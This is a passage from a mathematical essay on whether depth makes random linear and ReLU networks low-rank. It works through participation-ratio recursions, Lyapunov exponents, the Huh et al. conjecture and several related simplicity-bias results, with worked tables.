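This count is right only to an order of magnitude. The triangle law describes the L-th roots of the singular values, and when L is large, multiplying a singular value by a large factor barely changes its L-th root. In a network with L much smaller than n, the average squared singular value is one, but the largest is close to (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L, or about 273 for L = 100. The largest singular value, s1, is then 16.5, and its hundredth root is 1.03, close to the law's value of 1. Because s1 is larger than the law implies, fewer directions have singular values within a factor e of it. The more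 detailed density that Liu and colleagues derive for this regime gives about 0.8n/L such directions, or 32 in the example.

The error bound of Hanin and Paouris is consistent with such a difference. It allows the share of singular values below a given level to be off by an amount of order 1/√L, or around a tenth when L = 100, while the directions being counted are only about a fiftieth of the total.

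### Effective rank falls long before one direction wins

The participation ratio lets us follow this loss of directions layer by layer with an exact calculation. Let M be the product of the layers so far, T the sum of its squared singular values, and Q the sum of the fourth powers of its singular values. Equivalently, T is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of MᵀM, and Q is the trace of (MᵀM)². The participation ratio is T²/Q. Its average is hard to compute, but the averages of T² and Q, which we call A and B, are easy.

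Now multiply M by a new layer W with rows w1 to wn. The matrix G = MMᵀ has the squared singular values of M as its eigenvalues. The new T is the sum of wiᵀGwi over all rows, and the new Q is the sum of (wiᵀGwj)² over all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. Because W is isotropic, we can rotate the axes until G is diagonal. Only two facts about the entries of W are then needed: their squares average 1/n and their fourth powers average 3/n². They give three averages for a fixed M:

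- wiᵀGwi averages T/n.
- (wiᵀGwi)² averages (T² + 2Q)/n².
- (wiᵀGwj)² averages Q/n² when i and j differ.

There are n ways to pair a row with itself and n(n−1) ordered pairs of different rows. For different rows, wiᵀGwi and wjᵀGwj are independent, so their product averages T²/n². Adding everything up and then averaging over M gives

A′ = A + 2B/n,

B′ = A/n + (1 + 1/n)B,

where the primes mark the values after the new layer. Before the first layer M is the identity matrix, so A = n² and B = n.

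Two combinations of A and B make these equations easy to solve. Each layer multiplies A + 2B by 1 + 2/n, and it multiplies A − B by 1 − 1/n. Their starting values are n(n+2) and n(n−1). After L layers, therefore,

A + 2B = n(n+2)(1 + 2/n)^L,

A − B = n(n−1)(1 − 1/n)^L.

Solving for A and B and dividing one by the other gives

A/B = [(n+2)r + 2(n−1)] / [(n+2)r − (n−1)], with r = ((n+2)/(n−1))^L.

With L = 0 the formula gives n, as it should for the identity matrix. With L = 1 it gives (n² + 2)/(2n + 1), so even one wide Gaussian matrix has a participation ratio of about half its width.

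As long as L is much smaller than n, A/B is close to n/(L+1). The recursion shows why. While B is small compared with A, each layer increases B/A by about 1/n. This fraction starts at 1/n, so it reaches (L+1)/n after L layers. When both L and n are large, the formula depends only on γ = L/n and becomes

(e^(3γ) + 2) / (e^(3γ) − 1).

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | A/B | n/(L+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
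| 5 | 10 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.024 | 40 | 41 |

The two networks with L = n have the same value, although one is three times as wide. In the last row, a hundred layers reduce 4,096 directions to an effective 40, about 1% of the width. The matrix is effectively low-rank in that sense, but it is far from rank one, since its largest singular value is only slightly larger than the next few. The share of directions that matter is about 1/(L+1), which depends only on depth. Multiplying this share by the width n gives the number of directions that matter, which therefore depends on depth relative to width.

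### Rare draws distort the average

A/B is a ratio of two averages. Because T² equals Q times the participation ratio, A/B is also an average of the participation ratio in which each draw is weighted by Q, not the plain average. Draws with unusually large singular values count most, and in these draws a single direction tends to have grown far beyond the rest. A/B is therefore lower than the participation ratio of most draws.

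How much this matters again depends on L/n. The recursion implies that the standard deviation of T is about L/n times its average when L is much smaller than n. At L/n = 0.024, T therefore varies by only 2 or 3% between draws, so the figure of 40 should describe a typical network well.

At L = 4n, by contrast, the average of T² is about 1,000 times the square of the average of T, so a few enormous draws account for nearly all of it. The output lengths of individual vectors are skewed in the same way. For an input of length one, the median squared output length at this depth is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, although the average is still one.

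When L = 10n, the formula gives a participation ratio only 3 × 10⁻¹³ above one. In a typical draw the log-gap is at least 5, so s1² is at least 22,000 times s2², and the participation ratio exceeds one by up to 10⁻⁴. In both cases the product is rank one for practical purposes. The formula's error matters more around L = n, where its value of 1.15 suggests a more complete collapse than most draws would show.

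### What an infinite-width theorem compares

Huh and colleagues support their conjecture about depth with a theorem that seems to avoid the question of width. Under their Theorem 3.1, in the limit of infinite width, adding a layer to a linear network never increases the spectral entropy of its end-to-end matrix, provided all the weights come from the same normal distribution.

This entropy is infinite in the limit, because a product of a fixed number of Gaussian layers has an entropy a constant below the maximum, ln n. To get a finite quantity, the proof replaces the sum in the definition with an integral over the limiting distribution of the singular values. Huh and colleagues call the result the differential effective rank. Writing out the shares shows that it equals the entropy minus ln n, so the theorem compares only the constants for different depths.

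Taking the exponential turns each constant into a share of the width. The limiting distribution gives the following values, with the share according to the participation ratio, 1/(L+1), for comparison:

| Depth L | Exponential of spectral entropy, share of n | Participation ratio, share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 28% | 9% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 1.0% |

These shares fall steadily, as the theorem requires, although Huh and colleagues assert the sign of the final integral in their proof without showing the calculation. At any fixed depth, however, the number of directions grows in proportion to the width. A hundred layers leave about 150 directions by the entropy measure when n = 4,096, and ten times as many when the network is ten times wider. The theorem holds the depth L fixed while the width n goes to infinity, so L/n is zero in the limit at every depth, and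 the theorem does not establish when one direction begins to dominate.

Huh and colleagues plotted the singular values of random products of 2 to 16 matrices, at widths of 32 and 256, to see whether the limit describes finite networks well. At both widths, the curves resemble the limiting distribution and steepen with depth. At width 32 and depth 16, where L/n is 0.5, the infinite-width result n/(L+1) is still close to the value from the participation-ratio formula (1.9 versus 1.8). When L exceeds n, however, the infinite-width result predicts less than one direction, which is impossible.

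### Depths and widths of current networks

Large language models are much wider than they are deep. The model card *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters with 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so L/n is 0.013. A plain chain of 93 Gaussian matrices of that width would have a participation ratio of about 76, and its largest singular value would probably exceed the second by a few percent. But a real layer applies several matrices in succession. With four square matrices per layer, the chain would have 372 factors and a participation ratio of about 19, and L/n would still be only 0.05.

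Developers tend to increase depth and width together, so smaller models have similar proportions, and scaling up in this way does not bring a network any closer to rank one. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists seven baseline models in the style of Qwen3.5, from 8 layers of width 512 to 32 layers of width 2,048, all with L/n = 1/64. The corresponding plain chains would have participation ratios of about 56 for the smallest model and 62 for the largest, although the largest has four times as many layers. In a second series, modelled on OLMo3, L/n falls slightly, to 1/80 in the largest model.

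These figures describe chains of matrices, whereas the models also contain residual connections and normalisation, which change the result considerably. Even without those components, current networks are far too shallow for their width for one direction to dominate. A network 7,168 units wide would need more than 7,000 successive matrices to reach L = n.

Experiments on the low-rank effect often use much narrower networks. Many of the networks tested by Huh and colleagues have width 32 and depths of up to about 32. At the greatest depth, L/n = 1 and the formula gives a participation ratio of 1.15, so the theory predicts near-total collapse. Everett measures networks of 48 blocks at width 256, where L/n is at least 0.19. A network with a hundred layers and thousands of units in each has a much smaller L/n and should not be expected to collapse to the same degree.

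## In what sense is this a preference for simple functions?

Depth makes a random linear network more likely to compute a map that uses only a few directions of its input, and less likely to compute one that treats all directions alike. If "simple" means low-rank, this is a preference for simple functions. But it isn't a preference for functions with short descriptions, since the identity map has a very short description and is among the maps that depth makes rarest.

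### Why low rank counts as simple

The output of an n × n matrix of exact rank r depends on the input along only r perpendicular directions, and changing the input along the other n − r leaves it unchanged. A low-rank matrix also takes fewer numbers to specify. Its r independent columns take rn numbers, and each of the other n − r columns is a weighted sum of those, specified by r weights. The total is rn + r(n − r), or r(2n − r), compared with n² for an arbitrary matrix. With n = 100, this gives 199 numbers for rank one, 975 for rank five and 10,000 for full rank.

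A product of square Gaussian matrices has full rank, so describing it exactly takes all n² numbers, but an approximate description can be much shorter. Replacing all but the r largest singular values with zero gives the closest matrix of rank r, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values. For example, a 4×4 matrix with singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 differs from the closest rank-one matrix by about 10% of its size, so seven numbers are enough to describe it to that accuracy, compared with sixteen for an exact description.

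### Maps that become rare

A single Gaussian layer has no preference for low rank among matrices of equal size. Its probability density at a matrix is proportional to

exp(−n(s1² + s2² + … + sn²)/2),

which depends only on the sum of the squared singular values. The identity matrix, with n singular values of 1, has the same density as a rank-one matrix with s1 = √n.

With a second layer this is no longer true, and for 2×2 matrices the change is easy to calculate. Let c = (s1² + s2²)/(2s1s2), which is 1 when the two singular values are equal and grows as they separate. For one Gaussian layer, the probability that c exceeds x is 1/x, so c has density 1/c². A product of two layers has equal singular values only if the second layer exactly undoes the unequal stretching of the first, which requires the same value of c along matching axes. The density of the product at c = 1 is therefore the average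 of 1/c² over draws of the first layer. This is the integral of 1/c⁴ from 1 to infinity, which is 1/3, compared with a density of 1 at the same point for a single layer.

Adding a second layer makes nearly equal singular values three times rarer. s1 is within 10% of s2 in about one in 220 single 2×2 layers, one in 660 products of two layers, and one in 19,000 products of ten. The ten-layer calculation has to be finished numerically.

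Because of isotropy, the same applies to every rotation and reflection, whatever its overall scale. These include every reordering of the inputs, such as the identity and the map that reverses their order. A deep linear network can represent all of these maps exactly, but random weights are unlikely to produce them.

### Shrinkage is a different effect

Products of random numbers also tend to be small, which is different from a loss of rank but easily confused with it. The product w of two independent standard normal numbers has density K0(|w|)/π, where K0 is a modified Bessel function that goes to infinity at zero. The density peaks at zero because the product is small whenever either factor is small.

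Huh and colleagues suggest that this concentration near zero may be one reason why deeper networks have a lower effective rank after training. (They describe the product as a symmetric chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, but it is half the difference between two independent chi-squared variables.) But a peak at zero does not by itself imply anything about rank. When n = 1, the rank is always one, and dividing the product by its absolute value gives +1 or −1 with equal probability at every depth.

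For larger n, the equivalent step is to divide the end-to-end matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Any remaining effect of depth on the normalised matrix is a change in shape. Shrinkage and changes in shape can occur separately. Layers that are random rotations multiplied by ½ shrink every input but leave the singular values equal. With Gaussian layers of large enough variance, the singular values separate even though the typical output doesn't shrink.

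Shrinkage also biases the network towards a simple function, namely a constant one. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) gives an extreme case. In a ReLU network of fixed width with no bias terms (the constants that a layer can add to its outputs), each layer has some chance of outputting only zeros, and if one does, every later layer does too. As the depth increases, the probability that the network returns zero for a given input approaches one. Berchenko argues that deep, narrow networks are therefore biased by a different mechanism from wide, shallow ones. In a linear network, though, rescaling the output removes the shrinkage, but the singular values stay unequal.

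### From random draws to learning

Arguments about depth and simplicity often merge three claims:

- Random weights usually give low-rank maps.
- Low-rank maps take up more of the space of possible weights.
- A learner will therefore find low-rank maps.

Random Gaussian weights provably give linear networks low effective rank, subject to the conditions on depth and width. The claim about parameter volume needs a specified way to measure volume, because weight space has infinite volume and no region is a definite percentage of it. The claim must also be about effective rank, since the weights that give an exact rank below n have zero volume.

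For linear networks, the volume claim follows from the theorem under a natural measure, the uniform distribution on a ball of weights centred on zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same nonzero number leaves the effective rank of the end-to-end matrix unchanged, so the effective rank depends only on the direction of the vector of all Ln² weights. Every direction is equally likely under both independent Gaussian weights of equal variance and a uniform draw from the ball. The probability that Gaussian weights give an effective rank below some threshold therefore equals the fraction of the ball's volume with that property, whatever the ball's radius. Other measures can give different answers; for example, if every layer is a rotation, the end-to-end matrix has n equal singular values at any depth.

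The volume argument can also be made by counting dimensions. In a two-layer linear network with 2n² weights, the settings that produce a particular full-rank matrix form a set of dimension n². For a particular matrix of rank r, the dimension is larger by (n − r)²/4, rounded down. With n = 100, the set has 10,000 dimensions for a full-rank matrix and 12,450 for a rank-one matrix. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* similarly argues that networks in general lie on particularly high-dimensional sets of equivalent weights if they discard enough information about the input in early layers.

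However, there are far fewer rank-one matrices. The set of all settings that produce a rank-one matrix has 12,649 of the 20,000 dimensions, including the 199 needed to specify the matrix. The extra dimensions can therefore matter only by making matrices *near* low rank more probable.

Even if low-rank maps fill most of the weight space, a learner may not find them. The training examples may rule out every low-rank map. If they don't, random guessing chooses among the remaining maps in proportion to their volume, but gradient descent may not. Huh and colleagues reason that a typical search algorithm would probably find low-rank solutions because they make up most of the volume, but the October 2021 revision of their paper acknowledges that random sampling might never reach the weights that gradient descent explores.

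### How the volume claim became a conjecture

Huh and colleagues weakened their volume claim between versions of the paper. In the first version, from March 2021, they said they had proved that in the limit of infinite width, solutions of low effective rank take up a growing percentage of the volume as a linear network gets deeper. By October 2021 they presented this as a conjecture, alongside a separate theorem about the effective rank of the weights. The published version of 2023 also has the conjecture and the separate theorem.

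The theorem still supports part of the conjecture. In a very wide linear network, nearly all random draws have almost the same distribution of rescaled singular values. If an extra layer lowers the entropy of that distribution, the share of draws with entropy below any threshold between the old and new values rises from almost none to almost all. At a fixed width, the Lyapunov exponents show that the share of draws close to rank one approaches 100% as depth grows. Neither result shows that every additional layer increases the low-rank share at every finite width, and neither covers nonlinear networks.

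The conjecture also concerns embeddings, the representations of the inputs in the last hidden layer, rather than the functions themselves. In the October 2021 revision, Huh and colleagues write that they "do not make any claims on the simplicity of the function". The distinction matters little in a linear network, because the rank of the embedding follows from the rank of the weights, but it matters a good deal in a nonlinear one. Suppose the last hidden layer represents every input x as g(x) times one fixed vector. The embeddings then have rank one, even if g oscillates wildly and no short program computes it.

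### An entropy that comes from symmetry

More recently, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) derived a preference for low rank from the many weight settings that compute the same function. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, they study gradient descent with continuously added random noise, the amount of which is set by the temperature. They also add a penalty on the squared weights, because otherwise the weights could drift to infinity without changing the function. They calculate the distribution of functions after the process has settled, then let the penalty go to zero at fixed temperature.

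For a two-layer linear network, the resulting density of the end-to-end matrix W is the product of two factors. The first falls as W fits the data less well. The second, Ω(W), measures how many weight settings produce W, after dividing out the common rate at which that number grows to infinity for full-rank matrices. The logarithm of Ω is the "renormalized entropy" in the paper's title, which is unrelated to the spectral entropy.

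When n is even, Ω(W) is the average of v^(−n/2) over all subspaces of dimension n/2, where v is the factor by which W multiplies volumes inside the subspace. Ω(W) is therefore large when W nearly flattens many of these subspaces, which happens when its smaller singular values are close to zero.

For 2×2 matrices, the subspaces are single directions, and Ω is the average of one divided by the length of the output, over all unit inputs. This average equals one divided by the arithmetic-geometric mean of s1 and s2 (the common limit reached by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their arithmetic and geometric means). To isolate the effect of shape, the following values are for matrices whose squared singular values sum to 2:

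| s1/s2 | Ω |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 |

The preference for low rank is mild at this size, since Ω grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. It also comes with a preference for small matrices, as halving every entry of W doubles Ω for a 2×2 matrix and multiplies it by 16 for a 4×4 one. For n = 1, Ω is constant. The density is still a Bessel function K0 for any positive penalty, but its peak at zero becomes negligible compared with the rest of the density as the penalty vanishes.

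Portilheiro and colleagues tested the prediction by simulating 2,048 noisy training runs, with no penalty, of a two-layer network fitting the 4×4 identity matrix. The smaller singular values shifted towards zero, as the theory predicts, even though the target's four singular values are equal. A distribution based only on the error did not match the results. Some of the shift is probably the whole matrix shrinking, because Ω strongly favours small matrices at this size.

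Unlike the weights of an untrained network, the weights here follow a distribution that depends on the data and describes training that has run long enough for the starting weights not to matter. The penalty acts like a Gaussian distribution over the weights whose variance is the temperature divided by the strength of the penalty, so a vanishing penalty means an infinite variance instead of 1/n. Since rescaling the weights only rescales W, the limit corresponds to the part of the usual Gaussian prior that covers end-to-end matrices much smaller than a typical draw. The calculation for full matrices covers only two layers, so it doesn't show how the preference changes with depth.

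The order of the limits also matters. If the temperature goes to zero before the penalty does, the process selects the best-fitting matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. This too favours low rank, but because it minimises that sum, not because low-rank matrices have more weight settings. For training with no penalty, Portilheiro and colleagues prove only for networks whose layers are all diagonal that the distribution approaches their limit, and they conjecture that the same holds for full linear networks.

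### Short descriptions and uneven outputs

Much of the research on simplicity bias is about whether random networks favour functions with short descriptions, not about rank. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use substitutes such as how well the function's table of outputs compresses.

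Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied random networks that assign a 0 or a 1 to each string of bits. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, give their result as an approximate upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−(bK(f) + a)),

where K(f) is a computable substitute for the complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor.

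Because this is only an upper limit, it rules out probable complex functions but allows improbable simple ones. Berchenko cites a lower bound for functions built differently, as large random trees of AND and OR operations on m input bits. Such a tree computes any given function that needs g operations with probability at least ¼(8m)^(−g). For ten inputs and three operations, this is about one in two million. If all functions of ten bits were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Berchenko attributes the difference to building functions from random parts rather than choosing uniformly among them.

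Mingard and colleagues prove a more specific result about the perceptron, a single layer that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of input strings that receive a 1. With m input bits, no bias term and randomly signed weights, every t from 0 to 2^m − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−m), because for fixed weight magnitudes, each of the 2^m equally likely sign patterns gives a different t.

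With seven bits, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions with t = 1 each have a probability of 1/896. Many more functions have t near 64, so each of those is much less probable on average. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, meaning the entropy of the proportion of ones among the outputs. They also prove that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias in the limit of infinite width.

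In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd measure a function's simplicity by how many input bits must change to change its output. For very wide random ReLU networks with m input bits, they prove that the nearest input with a different classification is on average at least √(m/(2π ln m)) bits away, which is about 4 when m = 784. If bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to m, and was about m/3 in their simulations. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the nearest input with a different classification is on average one bit away, and random flipping takes two flips on average.

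### Results that lose their conditions

The common summary of this work, that neural networks prefer simple functions, omits most of what the results depend on. Mingard and colleagues point out that the complexity bound has a rigorous proof only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. The bound also assumes that the network is biased and does not explain why. De Palma and colleagues use an approximation in their proofs that is exact only at infinite width. They warn that with tanh activation, the distance to the nearest differently classified input can shrink exponentially with depth.

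Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, simple functions need not be likely overall, because there are usually many more complex ones. For example, a random perceptron is far more likely to compute the constant function than a typical function with balanced outputs, yet half of all random perceptrons assign a 1 to between a quarter and three quarters of the inputs. The theorem about Gaussian products, by contrast, concerns total probability, and it implies that nearly all draws from a deep enough linear network are close to rank one.

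### Where the two notions agree and differ

A typical low-rank matrix has a shorter description than a typical high-rank one. If each number takes 16 bits, an arbitrary 100×100 matrix takes 160,000 bits and a rank-one matrix about 3,200. The zero map is simple by both measures. But a matrix with a regular pattern can have a short description at any rank.

| Linear map | Rank | Free numbers to specify | Effect of depth on the probability of similar maps |
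|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | n | None | Lower |
| Random rotation | n | n(n−1)/2 | Lower |
| Average of the inputs, copied to every output | 1 | None | Higher |
| Rank-one matrix of size one with random directions | 1 | 2n − 2 | Higher |

The last column compares maps of the same overall size, in networks much deeper than they are wide. The prior of a Gaussian linear network is isotropic and depends only on singular values, so it can favour short descriptions only to the extent that low rank shortens them. The identity has exactly the same density as a random rotation, although it can be described in a few words and the rotation may take thousands of numbers. Averaging the inputs has no advantage over an arbitrary rank-one map of the same size.

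Low rank also differs from the insensitivity that De Palma and colleagues study. If two matrices have the same sum of squared singular values, a small random change in the input alters their outputs by the same mean squared amount, whatever their ranks. A rank-one matrix responds to changes in only one input direction, but its response there is √n times as strong as that of an n × n rotation with the same sum.

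For nonlinear functions, the measures of simplicity can also conflict with one another. The parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. A very short program computes it, but its output entropy is the highest possible, because half of its outputs are ones, and flipping any single input bit changes the output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a wide random network produces it with a probability exponentially small in m.

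A network with a single output separates the two biases. Its end-to-end matrix is one row of weights, which has rank one at every depth, so adding layers can't lower its rank. Because the Gaussian weights are isotropic, every direction of that row is equally likely, however many linear layers the network has. If the network outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, its function depends only on that direction, so it has the same prior over functions as a perceptron with no additional layers. Extra linear layers therefore don't strengthen the perceptron's bias towards uneven outputs. The stronger bias that Mingard and colleagues find in deeper networks must come from the ReLU steps between the matrices.

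## Does the argument hold for networks with nonlinear activations?

Near any single input, the argument also holds for random ReLU networks, and the singular values separate about twice as fast as in a linear network of the same width. The ReLU itself also makes the representations of different inputs more alike with each layer, even in infinitely wide networks, which lowers the rank of those representations. But a ReLU network can be nearly rank one around every input without being a low-rank function overall, because the input direction it is most sensitive to can change from one input to another.

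### A ReLU network near one input

Within a region of inputs where the same units stay at zero, a ReLU network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. The diagonal entries act as gates that are open (1) or closed (0). For example, if a layer's weights produce (3, −2), its gates are (1, 0) and its output is (3, 0).

With D_1 for the gates of the first layer, D_2 for those of the second and so on, the Jacobian is

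J = D_L W_L ⋯ D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.

Results on products of independent matrices do not apply directly to J, because the gates depend on the weights. A unit is open only when its weights point towards the input. However, Hanin and Nica (2018) prove in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that, at a single input, the singular values of J have the same distribution as if each gate were set by an independent coin toss.

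The reason is that flipping the signs of all the weights feeding one unit gives an equally likely set of weights but switches that unit's gate. The gate is therefore independent of the weights except for their overall sign. That sign does not affect the singular values, because flipping the matching column of the next matrix cancels it, and the flipped column is equally likely. The argument needs only independent weights with a continuous distribution symmetric about zero. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) makes a similar replacement for networks with symmetric random biases.

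A ReLU unit that is inactive at a given input outputs zero, so we can delete its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next. This leaves a product of Gaussian matrices with no activations between them, in which each layer's width is its number of active units, usually close to n/2. At a single input, the Jacobian of a random ReLU network of width n therefore has the singular values of a random linear network about half as wide.

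### The exponents of gated products

Haas and colleagues prove a theorem based on this picture for infinitely deep products. They assume independent layers, Gaussian weights with variance v, and gates that are each open with probability p, independently of the weights. They also require at least r open gates in every layer. Without that condition, some layer would eventually have all its gates closed, and the product would be zero from then on. The condition hardly matters at practical sizes, since with 128 units and p = ½, the probability that all the gates in a layer are closed is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

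Under these assumptions, the first r singular values have distinct Lyapunov exponents,

μk = ½ [log(2v) + average of ψ((t−k+1)/2)],

where the average is over the random number t of open units in a layer. This is the formula for linear networks with t in place of n. The remaining singular values eventually become exactly zero, because sooner or later a layer has only r open units. Gates thus remove exact rank, which ungated Gaussian layers never do. The rank of the product is the smallest number of open units in any layer, or about 53 for a typical product of 20 layers with 128 units each.

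For n = 128, the gap between the top two exponents is 0.0040 per layer without gates and 0.0081 when half the units are open. In a wide network with t open units per layer, the gap is about 1/(2t), so halving t doubles it.

The participation ratio shows the same doubling at finite depth. We can repeat the earlier recursion with weights of variance 2/n and gates that are open half the time. Averaging over the gates as well as the weights gives

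A′ = (1 + 1/n)A + 4B/n,

B′ = 2A/n + (1 + 3/n)B.

The combinations A + 2B and A − B again make the equations easy to solve. Each layer now multiplies A + 2B by 1 + 5/n instead of 1 + 2/n, and still multiplies A − B by 1 − 1/n. The earlier formula for A/B therefore still holds if r = ((n+5)/(n−1))^L. For large L and n, it becomes

(e^(6γ) + 2) / (e^(6γ) − 1), with γ = L/n,

which is exactly the linear result for a network twice as deep.

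| Width n | Depth L | A/B, linear | A/B, half the gates open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Random gates also make the size of the signal more variable. Hanin and Nica show that if depth and width grow in proportion, the log of the squared length of J times a fixed unit vector is approximately normal, with variance 5L/n and mean −5L/(2n). Without gates, the variance is 2L/n and the mean is −L/n. At L = n, the median squared length is therefore 0.08 with gates and 0.37 without, although the average is one in both cases. Most of these results do not require Gaussian weights. Hanin and Nica find that in wide networks the shape of the weight distribution changes the variance only slightly. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds how much the largest singular value of a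 gated product can change when independent Gaussian weights replace other weights, including weakly correlated ones.

### The correction at finite depth

The exponents describe infinite depth, and Haas and colleagues also estimate how far a finite product is from this limit. For the largest singular value, the correction is the same as the shortfall in the linear case, the average of −log |cos θ| for a random direction. It raises the average of log s1 by a constant (3.06 for n = 128) that does not depend on v or on how many gates are open. They print the correction with the opposite sign in their theorem, but the proof in their appendix implies an increase.

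We can check the correction on a product of 20 ungated layers of width 128. The exponent alone predicts log s1 = −0.08, and the corrected prediction is 2.98. The infinite-width formula for the largest singular value, which should be accurate at this ratio of depth to width, gives about 2.0. The correction has the right direction but overshoots because it assumes that the top singular values are already widely separated, which they are not at L/n = 0.16.

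The written proof that the exponents exist also has a gap. The standard theorem requires invertible matrices, and gated layers are not invertible. Haas and colleagues say they checked that the textbook proof still works under a weaker condition, but they do not write out the argument. This matters little for Gaussian weights, because deleting the closed units leaves ordinary Gaussian matrices, to which the calculation with lengths and volumes applies.

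### Different inputs become alike

The results so far concern one input and its immediate surroundings. Two inputs further apart usually have different gates, and this brings their representations closer together. In a linear network, a very wide random layer leaves the angle between any two fixed inputs almost unchanged. A ReLU layer reduces the angle because it sets negative values to zero. Its outputs are all zero or positive, so no two output vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart.

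For an infinitely wide layer the reduction is easy to calculate. Each unit receives two normal variables, one from each input, whose correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between the inputs. Averaging the product of their positive parts, and dividing by the average squared length, gives the new cosine:

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

If the inputs are perpendicular, θ = π/2, so sin θ = 1 and cos θ = 0. The cosine after the first layer is then 1/π, or 0.318. The corresponding angle is 1.247 radians, and putting it back into the formula gives a cosine of (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494 after the second layer. The third layer raises the cosine to 0.605.

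| ReLU layers | Cosine | Angle | Chance of different signs at the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 40% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 34% |
| 4 | 0.681 | 47° | 26% |
| 8 | 0.834 | 33° | 19% |
| 16 | 0.929 | 22° | 12% |

The last column is θ/π, the probability that a unit with random weights is positive for one input and negative for the other. If that unit is the network's output, this is the probability that the network classifies the two inputs differently. It falls as ReLU layers are added, which fits the finding of Mingard and colleagues that such layers strengthen the bias towards uneven outputs. The table does not depend on the variance of the weights, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases only rescales its representations. With other activations, such as tanh with large enough weights, nearby inputs can move apart.

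Once the angle is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so after many layers it is roughly 3π/L. It therefore shrinks slowly, to about five degrees after 100 layers. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, show that finite width adds a faster, exponential decline. For small angles in wide networks, their approximation implies that each layer changes log sin θ by about

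−θ/(3π) − 1/n.

The term −θ/(3π) comes from the growing similarity of inputs and does not depend on width. The term −1/n is minus the gap between the top two exponents of the gated product. Two very close inputs have almost the same gates, so the same product of matrices acts on their separation. The fluctuations also match. In Jakub and Nica's formula, the variance of log sin θ grows by about 2/n per layer, as does the variance of log(s1/s2) in a gated product.

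Since θ is about 3π/L, the similarity term is about 1/L, which is larger than 1/n when the network is shallower than it is wide. In ReLU networks with realistic proportions, distant inputs therefore become alike mainly because ReLU discards negative values, and much less because the top singular values separate.

Jakub and Nica tested their approximation on 5,000 random networks of width 256, using two inputs 0.1 radians apart. After 30 layers, the infinite-width rule gives an angle of about 0.076 radians, and adding the width term lowers this to about 0.068. The simulated angles at that depth did not differ significantly from their predicted distribution, whereas the infinite-width rule predicts no variation between networks.

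### The experiment on untrained networks

Huh and colleagues measured the rank of representations in random networks. Their networks had 32 inputs, 32 outputs and 32 units in every layer, and were 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers deep. For each depth, they drew the weights 4,096 times and passed 256 random inputs through each network. They computed the cosine between every pair of representations just before the final layer, which gives a 256×256 Gram matrix. They repeated this for linear and ReLU networks, with weights from normal and uniform distributions.

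In all four cases, the distribution of the Gram matrix's spectral entropy shifted towards lower values as depth increased. The plots cover entropies from 1.0 to 2.2, whose exponentials correspond to about 2.7 to 9 directions, out of a maximum of 32 for a width of 32. In a separate test with random linear networks on images of handwritten digits, the effective rank of the Gram matrix had an almost one-to-one relationship with that of the end-to-end matrix, so in linear networks the two measures track the same effect.

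The order of the depths is more informative than the values themselves, which do not fit a simple model of the experiment. If the inputs had no preferred direction, a single Gaussian layer of width 32 should leave about 18 directions by this measure, twice as many as the plots show. With fifteen ReLU layers, the infinite-width calculation gives perpendicular inputs a cosine of 0.92. The largest singular value of the Gram matrix is then at least 92% of the sum of the singular values, which limits the count to about 1.7, below the plotted range. The inputs or the networks may therefore have differed from this model in a way that affects the values.

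In linear networks, the shift with depth must come from the separation of singular values, because the only other thing that changes with depth is the overall scale, which does not affect the cosine. In ReLU networks, inputs also become more similar with depth, and the experiment does not isolate either effect. A rough calculation suggests that the growing similarity matters more. Over fifteen layers, it lowers log sin θ for perpendicular inputs by about 0.95, while the width term would lower it by about 0.47.

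A Gram matrix close to rank one can reflect two kinds of simplicity. If all the representations are nearly parallel, the network gives almost the same output, up to scale, for every input. If the singular values have separated, the representations can still point in opposite directions along one line, and so distinguish inputs sharply by a single property. Subtracting the average representation before computing the Gram matrix would remove the part that all the inputs share, but the cosine measure that Huh and colleagues used leaves it in.

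### Compositions of smooth random functions

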